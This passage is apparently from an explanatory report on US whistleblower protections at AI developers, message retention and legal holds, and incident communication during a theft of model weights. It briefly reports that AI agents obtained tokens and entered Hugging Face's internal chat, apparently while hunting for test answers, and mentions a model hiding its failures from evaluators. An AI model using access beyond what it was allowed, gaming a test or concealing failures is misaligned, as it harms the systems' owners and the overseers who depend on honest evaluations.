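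The bill has not passed. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on May 15, 2025, with sponsors from both parties. Twenty-two groups later urged the responsible Senate committee to support it, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. That bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). On November 17, Congress still had to negotiate the final defense bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*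 (2026).

If none of these bills passes with the protections before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. This may matter little for a bill with sponsors from both parties, though the bill will compete for time with the new majority's other priorities.

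Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the protections that California staff already have. The House bill covers the most powerful AI systems and would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The office of Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, said that it would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any employee in California can now report a company for violating its duties under SB 53. If Congress struck down those duties but kept the whistleblower section, most staff would have nothing left to report under it. However, in November Trahan's office published a summary under which more protective state laws would stand, so the effect depends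 on the final wording.

### What confidentiality agreements can still forbid

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They argued that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was not yet illegal.

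Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. It also may not make one that prevents her from reporting violations under California's general law. The federal bill would go further and void any agreement that requires her to take a retaliation claim to private arbitration before she can seek relief. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) cites AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill.

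These rules leave most of a confidentiality agreement in force. The company can still forbid Maya to discuss the storage flaw with a reporter, a university researcher or her partner. An agreement can also deter reports that it can't lawfully prevent, because few engineers will risk a lawsuit to find out whether a clause is valid. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either with a permanent notice in the workplace or in writing every year.

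### Would present law have protected Leopold Aschenbrenner?

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024, some time after he had sent board members a memo about weak protection against foreign spies. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had received a formal warning for sending the memo. Later, the company accused him of leaking a document, which he described as a brainstorming paper on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed sensitive details first and that colleagues often shared ideas this way. He also said the company told him that it fired him for the leak, rather than warning him again, because of the memo.

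OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his departure. It told *The New York Times* that it disputed his description of its security, including the 2023 forum breach, which it said it had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined. No court has examined either account.

Present law would treat the memo and the paper separately. A director probably counts as a person with authority over an employee, which would make the board an allowed recipient of the memo. But in 2024 California had no AI security law that the employee could have accused OpenAI of violating. SB 53 would help him now if the memo described a failure to protect weights as promised. It would help much less if the memo was about stolen training methods, because SB 53's security requirement concerns weights. The federal bill would cover both kinds of memo, since it refers to technology in general.

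Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect him for sharing the paper with the three outside researchers, because they are not allowed recipients under either. Safety staff who give information to an outside evaluator without permission could also be unprotected. OpenAI appears to have alleged that three researchers it fired in October 2026 had done this.

The burden of proof might make the biggest difference. Under SB 53, an employee must show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. If Aschenbrenner could prove what he says the company told him about the memo, he would have met his burden. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him over the paper alone, perhaps by showing that it had fired others for similar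 sharing.

This rule helps only if the original complaint qualifies for protection. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns played no part. Child safety is probably outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so unless she had reported a violation of some law, she would have to make her case without the shift in the burden of proof.

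### When the employer is the adversary

Maya's threat model changes when she decides to report. She now wants to hide her identity, and the fact that she has contacted anyone, from a company that manages her laptop, runs her accounts and records which files she opens.

She should therefore not use company equipment for anything related to the report, including looking up lawyers. An encrypted app doesn't help on a managed laptop, where the employer's software may be able to see the screen. Her own phone is safer if she has never let the company manage it and has not linked its messaging apps to her work computer. She should also stay off the office Wi-Fi, because the company could see that her phone had connected to a regulator's website.

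Access logs are harder to avoid, because they have probably already recorded what Maya opened. Suppose 60 people can open the audit of the weight storage, and 12 of them did so last month. Only three of those 12 also attended the meeting where an executive described what the board had heard. If Maya's report mentions both, the company has three suspects. She can leave out the meeting, or describe the flaw as something that anyone who uses the storage system could notice. She should not open more files to fill in the gaps, because each one adds a log entry close to the date of her report.

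If each reader's copy of a document has slightly different wording, a quotation or a photograph of a page can reveal whose copy it came from. Maya can describe the contents in her own words and give the regulator the document's title, date and location, so that investigators can demand the original from the company. If they request that exact document, the company may suspect that somebody inside pointed to it, so she should ask them to request a wider set of records.

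An employee who copies thousands of files as evidence for a safety report is usually making a mistake. Copying that many files is more likely to trigger a security alert, and it gives the company a reason to fire her that is unrelated to her report. It also puts sensitive material on a home computer that a spy might break into.

Reporting anonymously can make a retaliation case harder to win. Maya would have to connect her firing with her report, which is difficult if the company can credibly say it didn't know who made it. A dated account in her lawyer's files would help prove what she reported and when, but not what her managers knew. If she has already complained openly to her manager, an anonymous report to a regulator may conceal little, and she might be better off putting her name on it.

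### Whom should she tell?

| Recipient | What Maya can give it | What it can keep confidential | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hotline | Full technical details | Her name, if she never gives it and the details don't identify her | The company runs it |
| Regulator | Details of a suspected violation, in confidence | Usually her name, though an investigation or lawsuit may reveal it | May lack the expertise or power to get a quick fix |
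| Her own lawyer | Everything needed for advice on reporting a suspected violation | Nearly everything, under attorney-client privilege | Can't fix the storage |
| Independent support group | A general description, without secrets | Whatever it promises to, unless a court orders otherwise | Generally not a protected recipient |

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the person every month on its investigation, so the reporting system needs a way to send replies to an anonymous person. The developer must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, which could help Maya correct what the board believes. But if she writes only that "the board has been misinformed," the executive who misinformed it may be among the readers. The law excludes an officer or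 director from receiving a report only if it alleges wrongdoing by that person, so she needs to name him. Good faith is enough to use this channel, but to be protected from retaliation she needs reasonable cause for what she says, even when she reports internally.

Regulators can demand records and impose penalties. SB 53 lets covered employees use the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline. New York's attorney general has also invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Maya should check with a lawyer before she uses another state's portal, because the attorney general on SB 53's list of recipients for danger reports is probably only California's.

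The employee needs her own lawyer. Even a discreet company lawyer represents the company, which can decide to use what she tells him. Her own lawyer can also contact a regulator without giving her name, so she can find out whether the regulator is interested before she commits herself.

Support groups can help Maya find that lawyer and decide whether to report. In the United States, they include the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project, which both back the federal bill. Their staff may have seen many similar cases. If one of their lawyers takes her on as a client, she can speak more freely. Until then, she can say that she works at an AI company and has a security concern, without saying which system is weak.

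### Could a report help a thief?

Developers have a reasonable argument for limiting some disclosures. A good report on how weights are poorly stored would also help someone steal them. Each outside recipient weakens the company's limits on who knows such details, and a state agency's inbox may be much easier to break into than the company's own systems. An employee who sees only one part of the defenses may raise a false alarm, and a thief could claim afterward that he was collecting evidence.

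The limits on who may receive a disclosure already address part of this objection. None of the US rules in the table protects publication, and the trade-secret immunity requires confidentiality. Maya can also report the weakness without explaining how to exploit it. A regulator needs to know that one person can copy the weights, although the company promised that copying them would take two. It doesn't need the server's address or the commands, at least until it has a secure way to receive them. A court can also compare what the thief copied with what he reported. Someone who uploaded a thousand files and told no authority about them will struggle to present himself as a whistleblower.

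Keeping quiet is also risky, because the flaw remains. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a 2 percent chance of finding it in any month. Over a year, the chance of a theft is about 21.5 percent (1 − 0.98^12). If Maya's report doubles the monthly risk to 4 percent because more people know, but gets the flaw fixed in two months, the chance falls to about 8 percent (1 − 0.96^2). If nobody fixes the flaw for a year at the doubled risk, the chance rises to about 39 percent.

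The developers' argument against disclosure is therefore stronger when the people told can't get the flaw fixed than when they can. It supports using the internal channel first when that channel works. It gives much less support to keeping the report inside a company whose executives have already misinformed the board, since the people who would have to order the repair may not want to admit that it's needed. Developers disagree about how much protection staff should have, and Anthropic, for one, supported SB 53.

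## Which messages must be kept, and what does keeping them risk?

If Maya's company fires her after she reports the weak storage, her best evidence may be a chat message warning her manager. A thief who read that message would learn where the weak storage is. A court may punish the company for destroying evidence if it deletes the message, but someone has to guard the message for as long as the company keeps it.

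Most companies that delete chat messages do so on a schedule they choose, such as 30 days after a message is posted. A legal hold is an instruction to interrupt that schedule and keep records that may matter to a lawsuit or investigation. A statutory retention period is the minimum time the law requires a company to keep a certain type of record, even if no dispute is expected.

| | Routine deletion schedule | Legal hold | Statutory retention period |
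|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company | The company's lawyers, once the law requires it | A legislature or regulator |
| When it starts | When someone sends the message | When the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit or investigation | Usually when someone creates the record |
| What it covers | Everything in one system, such as all chat | Anything relevant to the dispute, in any system | The types of record that the law names |
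| When it ends | After a fixed time | When the dispute is over | After the period in the law |

If a message falls under more than one of these, the company has to keep it until the last of them allows deletion.

US law generally doesn't require AI developers to keep every chat message, whereas securities brokers must keep their business messages for at least three years. Developers still need some records to protect themselves. For example, a developer accused of failing to follow the framework it published under SB 53 may have to show who approved access to the weights, or why it judged a model safe to release.

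### When does a company have to stop deleting?

US courts expect a company to preserve evidence once it reasonably anticipates litigation, which can be well before anyone sues. This duty comes from earlier court decisions. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure deals with lost electronic records but does not create the duty, as Grimm (2015) explained for the Federal Judicial Center.

Suppose Maya warns her manager about a safety concern in company chat on February 20, and the company fires her on March 1. On March 10 her lawyer threatens to sue. The chat system deletes messages after 30 days, so the warning will disappear on March 22 unless the company saves it. The company certainly has a duty to save it by March 10, and probably has had that duty since March 1, because an employee who is fired just after raising a safety concern may well sue.

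A company that plans to sue has the same duty. If it suspects that a departing engineer took files, it has to save its own messages about him, including embarrassing ones about how easily he could open the files.

When the February 20 message turns out to be missing, Rule 37(e) leads the judge through several questions:

1. Should the company have kept the message because it anticipated litigation?
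2. Did the company lose it by failing to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore the message or get it from somewhere else?

The judge can impose sanctions under the rule only if every answer is yes. If Maya's manager still has the message in an email notification, Maya can get it from there and the company avoids sanctions. If no copy exists and the loss harms Maya's case, the judge may order whatever is needed to repair the harm, such as letting her tell the jury about the missing message.

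The severe sanctions require proof that the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. The judge may then presume that the lost message was bad for the company, tell the jury that it may or must presume the same, or decide the whole case against the company. Carelessness isn't enough, so a company whose IT team forgot to change a setting is in much less trouble than one whose executive turned on disappearing messages an hour after the lawyer's letter arrived.

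### What have US agencies said about disappearing messages?

In January 2024, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced new wording for the letters, subpoenas and other demands they send to companies. The department's *Justice Department and the FTC Update Guidance that Reinforces Parties’ Preservation Obligations* lists Slack, Microsoft Teams and Signal among the tools that more companies now use, and notes that some such tools can delete messages immediately and permanently. It warns that failing to produce such messages may lead to obstruction of justice charges.

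The agencies said their requests had long covered messages of this kind. They did not ban disappearing messages or claim to create a new duty. The new wording matters mostly as evidence of intent, because a company that leaves its deletion timers running after receiving a letter about disappearing messages can't easily claim that nobody thought of them.

Eleven months later, CISA noted in its guidance recommending Signal that disappearing messages can enhance privacy. Cooley called the government's positions inconsistent and said companies might have to choose between secure communications and compliance. The conflict is narrower, because an engineer can turn off the deletion timer and still send encrypted messages. But her employer then has to collect those messages from her phone. Signal's timer also applies to everyone in a chat, so by turning it on, one person can delete messages that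 a colleague has a duty to keep.

Financial regulators have punished poor record keeping most heavily. From 2021 to January 2025, the SEC charged more than 100 firms whose employees had discussed business over text messages and other apps, and the penalties totaled more than $2 billion. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission imposed more than $1.23 billion on 28 institutions, an average of about $44 million each. In September 2024, two SEC commissioners objected that firms appeared to have no achievable way to comply. These penalties are weak evidence of what an AI developer would face, because the firms had a specific legal duty to keep their messages. The Justice Department's guidance on compliance programs is more relevant to how prosecutors treat other companies. It tells prosecutors to consider how a company governs its messaging apps, and a company that cannot produce messages may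 get a worse settlement offer.

### Google's 24-hour chats

Google had a policy of deleting internal chats after 24 hours and trained employees to include company lawyers in sensitive conversations. Judges in three antitrust cases criticized its failure to save chats, but their responses differed.

In the case over Google's app store, Judge James Donato found that Google had intentionally failed to preserve relevant evidence. He concluded that it was reasonable and proportionate to tell the jury it could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google, according to *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* by Edelman, a critic of Google's conduct.

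Judge Amit Mehta decided the search case in August 2024 and imposed no sanctions. He wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail. But the sanctions the government requested would not have changed his conclusions about liability, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*. He warned that a company that relies on its employees to identify and preserve relevant evidence "does so at its own peril."

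In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had shown a "systemic disregard" of the rules on preserving evidence in the advertising technology case. She too declined to sanction the company "at this juncture," according to IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025).

Google escaped sanctions in two of the three cases, but an AI developer would be unwise to copy its policy. Google lost both on the main questions anyway. Neither case had a jury, so an instruction about missing chats would have had less effect than in Donato's courtroom. A company facing a closer case, or a jury, could lose because of the messages it deleted.

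### OpenAI's messages in court

Authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis (LibGen), and the company made them into two datasets that it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted the datasets in mid-2022. *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2026), an opinion by the district judge in charge of the case, describes the dispute over why OpenAI deleted them.

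The plaintiffs wanted to read what OpenAI's staff had written about the deletion. OpenAI claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. On October 1, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected that claim for most of the requested documents, which included Slack messages and emails, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

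One Slack conversation involved ten people, including company lawyers. Wang found that the vast majority of the messages asked for no legal advice and that the lawyers gave none. The only contribution from a lawyer was to rename the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear." Wang ruled that the name and the change were not privileged either, according to *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits. A channel name that reveals little is good security, but changing the name partway through a conversation may look like concealment.

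Real requests for legal advice have been better protected. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its communications with lawyers about the deletion as well, reasoning that OpenAI had given up the privilege. OpenAI had told the plaintiffs that it deleted the datasets "due to non-use," and later claimed that all its reasons were privileged. Judge Sidney Stein set that order aside in February 2026, ruling that the words "due to non-use" revealed no legal advice and so did not give up the privilege.

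A message that asks a lawyer for advice about a legal risk is probably privileged, but adding a lawyer to a channel doesn't make a conversation among engineers privileged. For the same reason, Google's practice of including lawyers wouldn't make its messages privileged.

What such messages reveal can greatly change the damages in a copyright case. If a court finds that an infringement was willful, it may award up to $150,000 per work, whereas a defendant who proves good faith may pay as little as $200 per work. OpenAI has said it won't argue that it believed its conduct was legal. This helps it keep its lawyers' messages confidential, but gives up a defense that could lower the damages.

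The LibGen messages were about three years old when Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them. A 30-day deletion schedule would have erased them in 2022, before the authors sued. Whether that would have been lawful depends on whether OpenAI already anticipated a suit. Wang rejected an argument that OpenAI lost its privilege simply because it deleted the datasets under "substantial legal uncertainty," but that ruling did not address the duty to preserve.

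People may also remember what a document said after every copy is deleted. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, wrote a memo to its board in 2023 that accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of a "consistent pattern of lying." Fortune (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed this in court on May 11, 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had already answered lawyers' questions about his time at OpenAI and Altman's firing in a deposition, which a LessWrong user posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. If every copy of the memo had been deleted, the lawyers could still have asked him what it said. His memory might have been less accurate than the memo, and the board would have had no text to correct it with.

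### What do the 2026 inquiries require?

The FTC and the Senate opened inquiries into AI developers in 2026. A developer that receives a demand from the FTC has to stop deleting the records the demand covers, including messages on Signal or personal phones if staff used them for work. The preservation wording announced in 2024 came from the FTC's competition bureau, so a letter about consumer protection may be worded differently, but the duty to preserve doesn't depend on the wording.

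Congress has not set a general period for which private companies must keep their messages. But federal law makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct an inquiry by either chamber or one of its committees. A letter from a single senator may not count as an inquiry, but a company that receives such a letter should probably still save the relevant messages, because an event that interests a senator is also likely to interest regulators and people who want to sue.

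A developer's obligations are less clear if it has received no letter. News that an agency is examining the industry doesn't oblige every company in it to keep every message. But if the company has had an incident like the one under investigation, its lawyers should probably expect questions and issue a hold for that incident.

Stopping all deletion would, over time, give an intruder many more messages to steal. It would also be the easiest response and would satisfy the lawyers, since an inquiry into safety practices could involve almost any team.

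### How much does a long archive expose?

Suppose a team sends 200 messages a day, and an intruder copies everything in its chat system:

- With 30-day retention, he gets 200 × 30 = 6,000 messages.
- With five-year retention, he gets 200 × 365 × 5 = 365,000 messages, about 61 times as many.

This comparison assumes that the intruder copies the messages once and leaves. If he stays unnoticed for 60 days, he also gets 12,000 new messages under either policy. The totals become 18,000 and 377,000, a ratio of about 21. Short retention limits how many old messages an intruder can read, but it doesn't stop him from reading new ones.

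Old messages are also worth less to most thieves. If a message about training methods loses half its value every six months, five years of messages are worth only about nine times as much as the last 30 days of messages. The half-life is an assumption, and it would be much longer for messages about an unfixed flaw or an insight that gives a competitive advantage for years. It also doesn't apply to litigants. For the authors suing OpenAI, messages from 2022 were more useful than anything from the month before the order.

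### The TeleMessage breach

An archive can also undo the encryption of the messages it collects. TeleMessage, an Israeli company, sold a modified version of Signal called TM SGNL to organizations that needed to keep their staff's messages. Mike Waltz used TeleMessage while he was US national security adviser, and the federal government had used it since at least February 2023. In May 2025, hackers broke into the company's archive:

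1. A user wrote a message in TM SGNL.
2. The app sent the message to its recipients, and also sent a copy toward her employer's archive. TeleMessage's documentation promised end-to-end encryption all the way from the phone to that archive.
3. The copy passed through TeleMessage's server, which could read it. Lee (2025), in *Despite misleading marketing, Israeli company TeleMessage, used by Trump officials*, reached this conclusion from the app's source code. A public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-47729* (2025), likewise states that the server held copies in readable text.
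4. The server let anyone on the internet download a snapshot of its working memory, including chat messages that it was handling. Hackers took thousands of these snapshots on May 4.
5. DDoSecrets, a group that publishes leaked data, released 410 gigabytes of them later that month. Lee described the release in *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server* (2025).

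The stolen data included private Telegram messages belonging to the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and a list of hundreds of US Customs and Border Protection employees, according to SecurityWeek. CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Lee identified the Washington, DC police, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and JP Morgan among hundreds of TeleMessage's customers.

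The archive received copies of every TM SGNL user's conversations and was much less secure than the phones, so nobody had to break Signal's encryption to read them. People who wrote to a TM SGNL user from an ordinary Signal account could have had their messages copied too, and comparing safety numbers would not have warned them.

A shorter retention period would not have fully solved this problem, because the snapshots captured messages as they passed through the server. A safer design encrypts each copy on the phone so that only the employer can decrypt it and the archiving company never handles readable text. TeleMessage claimed to offer roughly this, so a buyer should have an independent expert check where the text is readable and who holds the keys, rather than rely on the vendor's description.

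### Would a short official record be enough?

A company could let routine chat expire after 30 days and keep only a short official record of important decisions in a separate archive. Each entry would state what the team decided and why, who approved it, and who disagreed. The archive would have its own logins and only a few readers, and neither the chat system's search nor an AI assistant could reach it.

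If the team adds two entries a day and keeps them for five years, the archive will hold 3,650 entries. Together with 6,000 chat messages, that makes 9,650 items, 97 percent fewer than if the company kept all chat for five years. But the item count overstates the reduction in risk, because an entry summarizing a decision is more useful to a thief than a typical chat message. If each entry is as useful as 50 messages, the total is equivalent to 188,500 messages, and the reduction is only about half.

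Most of the benefit therefore depends on guarding the archive well. Suppose an intruder has a 5 percent chance each year of copying the chat system and a 1 percent chance of copying the archive. If all chat stays in the chat system for five years, the expected yearly loss is 5 percent of 365,000, or 18,250 messages. With the official record, it is 5 percent of 6,000 plus 1 percent of 182,500, or the equivalent of 2,125 messages. If the archive is as easy to break into as the chat system, the expected loss rises to about 9,400. Keeping training recipes out of the entries would reduce the loss, since an entry can record that a team changed its method without explaining the new one.

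The people who write the official record may also leave out whatever makes them look bad. Maya's manager could record that his team reviewed the storage system and omit her warning. After 30 days, only his version would remain. To prevent this, the company could let any employee archive an original message without a manager's approval. Maya could then save her warning without taking home a copy, an act that might breach her confidentiality agreement. Some staff would save too much, but archiving one message in a hundred would add only 3,650 messages over five years.

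Safety problems can also take longer than 30 days to appear. An evaluator who discovers in June that a model has been hiding its failures may need to know what the training team discussed in January. The company could keep messages in channels about training changes and test results for a year. If those channels carry 20 of the 200 daily messages, they would hold 7,300 messages instead of 600, which is a reasonable risk if the messages help staff understand a dangerous model.

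A legal hold overrides all of this. Once the company reasonably anticipates a lawsuit or investigation, it has to keep the original messages about that subject, not just the short record. Mehta's warning applies here, so an administrator should turn off deletion for everyone involved rather than leave engineers to decide which of their chats a court might want. The company should also tell them to switch off deletion timers in any private app they have used for the subject, and not to erase or replace their phones until someone has copied the messages.

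The hold can preserve only messages that still exist when it begins. Suppose the company takes five days to decide on a hold and put it in place. With 30-day deletion, it loses the oldest 1,000 of the 6,000 messages it had at the start. With 24-hour deletion, it loses all the messages it had at the start and most of what staff wrote during those five days. A 30-day schedule exposes more messages to an intruder, but it is much easier to defend in court.

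A hold should cover only the people and subjects in dispute. If it covers 20 of the team's 200 daily messages and lasts two years, the company will have 14,600 messages under the hold and 5,400 others from the past 30 days, or 20,000 in all. A hold on everything would leave it with 146,000. The messages under the hold deserve the same protection as the official record, because somebody has already picked out the ones that matter. Large AI developers may face several lawsuits at once, so holds often overlap. Unless a lawyer reviews the holds regularly and lifts those no longer needed, the 30-day schedule will gradually stop applying to the most sensitive conversations.

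## How should staff communicate during a suspected theft or safety incident?

During a suspected theft, the thief may be reading staff messages as they are sent. If he sees a message such as "we've spotted him on the backup server", he may leave that server, delete his traces, or copy whatever he can before the company cuts him off.

During an incident, more people need sensitive information just when sharing it is most dangerous. Perhaps five engineers normally need to know how the servers that hold the model weights connect to the internet, but lawyers, executives, the cloud provider and outside investigators may all need some of those details by the next morning. Some laws also set deadlines for telling the authorities, which can pass while the company is still working out what happened.

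### Why prepare a separate channel?

An out-of-band channel is a means of communication separate from the systems that may be compromised. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), by the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, lists communicating over the affected network as a common mistake and advises responders to keep all their communications out of band. Otherwise, intruders may be able to monitor the response. *Scattered Spider* (2023), an FBI and CISA advisory, describes how the criminal group of that name searched its victims' Slack, Microsoft Teams and email for discussion of the break-in. Its members also often joined the responders' conference calls, probably to learn how the responders were hunting them.

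AI agents can get into staff chat too. During the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained every type of access token for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform and got into it, according to OpenAI's technical report. They may not have read the responders' messages, and they seem to have been looking for answers to a test, but Hugging Face's staff could not have known that at the time. If the suspected intruder is a company's own model, responders also need to keep AI assistants out of the incident channel, especially any that run on that model.

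A security team can test whether a channel is separate by assuming that an intruder controls every administrator account in the company. A second chat app fails this test if people sign in to it with their company login, or if it sends password resets to their company email. Company-managed phones fail if the intruder can install software on them through the management system. A good arrangement for most developers would be an end-to-end encrypted messenger on about twenty phones kept for emergencies, with accounts that don't depend on any company system. Each member also needs a printed card with the others' phone numbers, because the company directory may be unavailable or an intruder may have changed it.

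The company has to set up the emergency group and phones in advance, because an intruder in a compromised chat can follow a link to a new group or post a link of his own. The phones also need a test every few months to make sure that they hold a charge and their apps are up to date.

A separate channel has drawbacks. One of its members could be the thief, and someone has to keep a record, which workplace chat would have done automatically.

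### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. on Saturday, February 6, 2027, monitoring software alerts Nadia, the on-call security engineer at a large AI developer in California. The weight store has been sending data to an unfamiliar address at 400 megabits per second for six hours. That adds up to about 1.08 terabytes, just over half of a two-terabyte model. At the same speed, the rest would take about five more hours.

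| Time | Who hears, and how | Identity check | What they leave out | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sat. 2:15 a.m. | Omar, who leads incident response, by phone | Nadia dials the number on her card, and they exchange code phrases printed there | The model's name and the server's address | The times of the alert and the call |
| 2:40 a.m. | The infrastructure lead, the head of security and a company lawyer, in the emergency group | Omar phones each of them first, then checks the member list against his card | Passwords, keys and guesses about who did it | Who decided to cut the connection, and why |
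| 6 a.m. | Leo, an engineer whose login the intruder used, by video call | The head of security calls his number on a printed staff list | What the logs show | The questions and Leo's answers |
| 8 a.m. | The chief executive and the board chair, by phone; the cloud provider, on its emergency line | Numbers on the card and in the provider's contract | For the board, technical details; for the provider, which model is involved | What they know, what they don't, and when the next update is due |
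| Noon | All staff, in company chat | Staff can call a help desk number printed on their badges | The evidence and the suspected route in | The exact wording |
| 6 p.m. | The head of dangerous-capability testing, in person; the FBI, by phone | The FBI's published number; a callback before sending files | For the tester, how the intruder got in | Confirmation that the stolen data was model weights |
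| Tue. to Thu. | Regulators, through their reporting systems | Addresses the lawyer saved in advance; a call to confirm receipt | Instructions for exploiting the flaw | Copies of the reports and receipts |
| March 8 | The board and investigators get the full closing report, staff a shorter one | Named readers, using their own logins | In the staff version, anything that would still help an intruder | The timeline, decisions, disagreements and missed warnings |

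The first hard decision is whether to cut the connection. An intruder who notices that the company has found him may destroy evidence or switch to another way in, and the five countries' agencies warned responders against blocking an intruder's addresses too early. But Omar has at most five hours before the whole model is gone, so he has the infrastructure lead copy the server's memory and then disconnect the server. If Nadia can't reach Omar, she needs the authority to do this herself. Security practitioners reached a similar conclusion in a post-mortem of the Hugging Face intrusion, which discusses giving named people the authority in advance to shut down AI agents, according to SANS's *SEC536*, a course page by one of the post-mortem's authors.

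Nadia and Omar use code phrases because software can imitate a familiar voice. Calling a number from the card also helps, but it fails if someone has moved Omar's number to another phone. An attacker would have to defeat both checks. Nadia and Omar should replace the phrases after the incident, since several people will have said them aloud.

Leo may be the thief, or someone may have stolen his login. Omar should suspend Leo's accounts and secure his work laptop before anyone calls him. The head of security can then ask Leo when he last logged in and whether anybody has asked him for a code, without telling him what the logs contain. She should write in the record that someone used Leo's account. Writing that Leo copied the weights would be a guess, and it could harm him if the record leaked or turned up in a lawsuit.

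The company has to assume that the intruder will read the noon notice, so it might say: "The research storage network is offline. Please don't try to reconnect to it. Report any unexpected login request by phone. The next update is at 6 p.m." He would learn little from this that he hadn't already learned from losing his connection. Calling the shutdown routine maintenance would be a lie that a court could later read, and it would make an engineer who had noticed something odd on Friday less likely to mention it.

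Responders who paste logs into an outside AI service to search them risk creating another leak, because the logs may contain working passwords. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own servers, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. It advised other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

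The head of capability testing needs to know which model the thief has, because she can say what he might do with it. She doesn't need to know how he got in. If she thinks he could soon use it to hurt people, the company has to act much faster than its ordinary reporting deadlines require.

### When does the law require a report?

The company in the example is a large frontier developer under SB 53, does business in New York, and has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary and explains in more detail how a developer can comply with the AI Act.

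| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | Does stealing weights count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Probably as in California, whose law New York largely followed |
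| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The definition of a serious incident doesn't mention weights |
| EU code of practice | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach; two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The same as under the AI Act | Yes, the code names it |

The company could be said to have become aware of the theft at 2:10 a.m., when Nadia saw the traffic, or at 6 p.m., when someone confirmed that it contained weights. Counting from the 2:10 alert is safest, because that is the earliest time anyone could later claim the company knew. New York's 72 hours then end at 2:10 a.m. on Tuesday, February 9, the code's five days on Thursday, February 11, and California's 15 days on Sunday, February 21.

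Under California's SB 53, a developer might have nothing to report if a thief copied a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, unless someone was hurt. Even the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. If the head of testing believes that lives are at risk, the company should call the police without waiting for its lawyers to decide whether the event meets that definition. The company should probably file the state reports in any case, because it may later discover facts that bring the event under the definition.

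The code allows the first report to be incomplete. Developers then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after resolving it. If Nadia's company resolves the incident on March 8, the final report is due by May 7. The company can therefore write "we don't yet know how the intruder got the login" in February and explain it in a later report.

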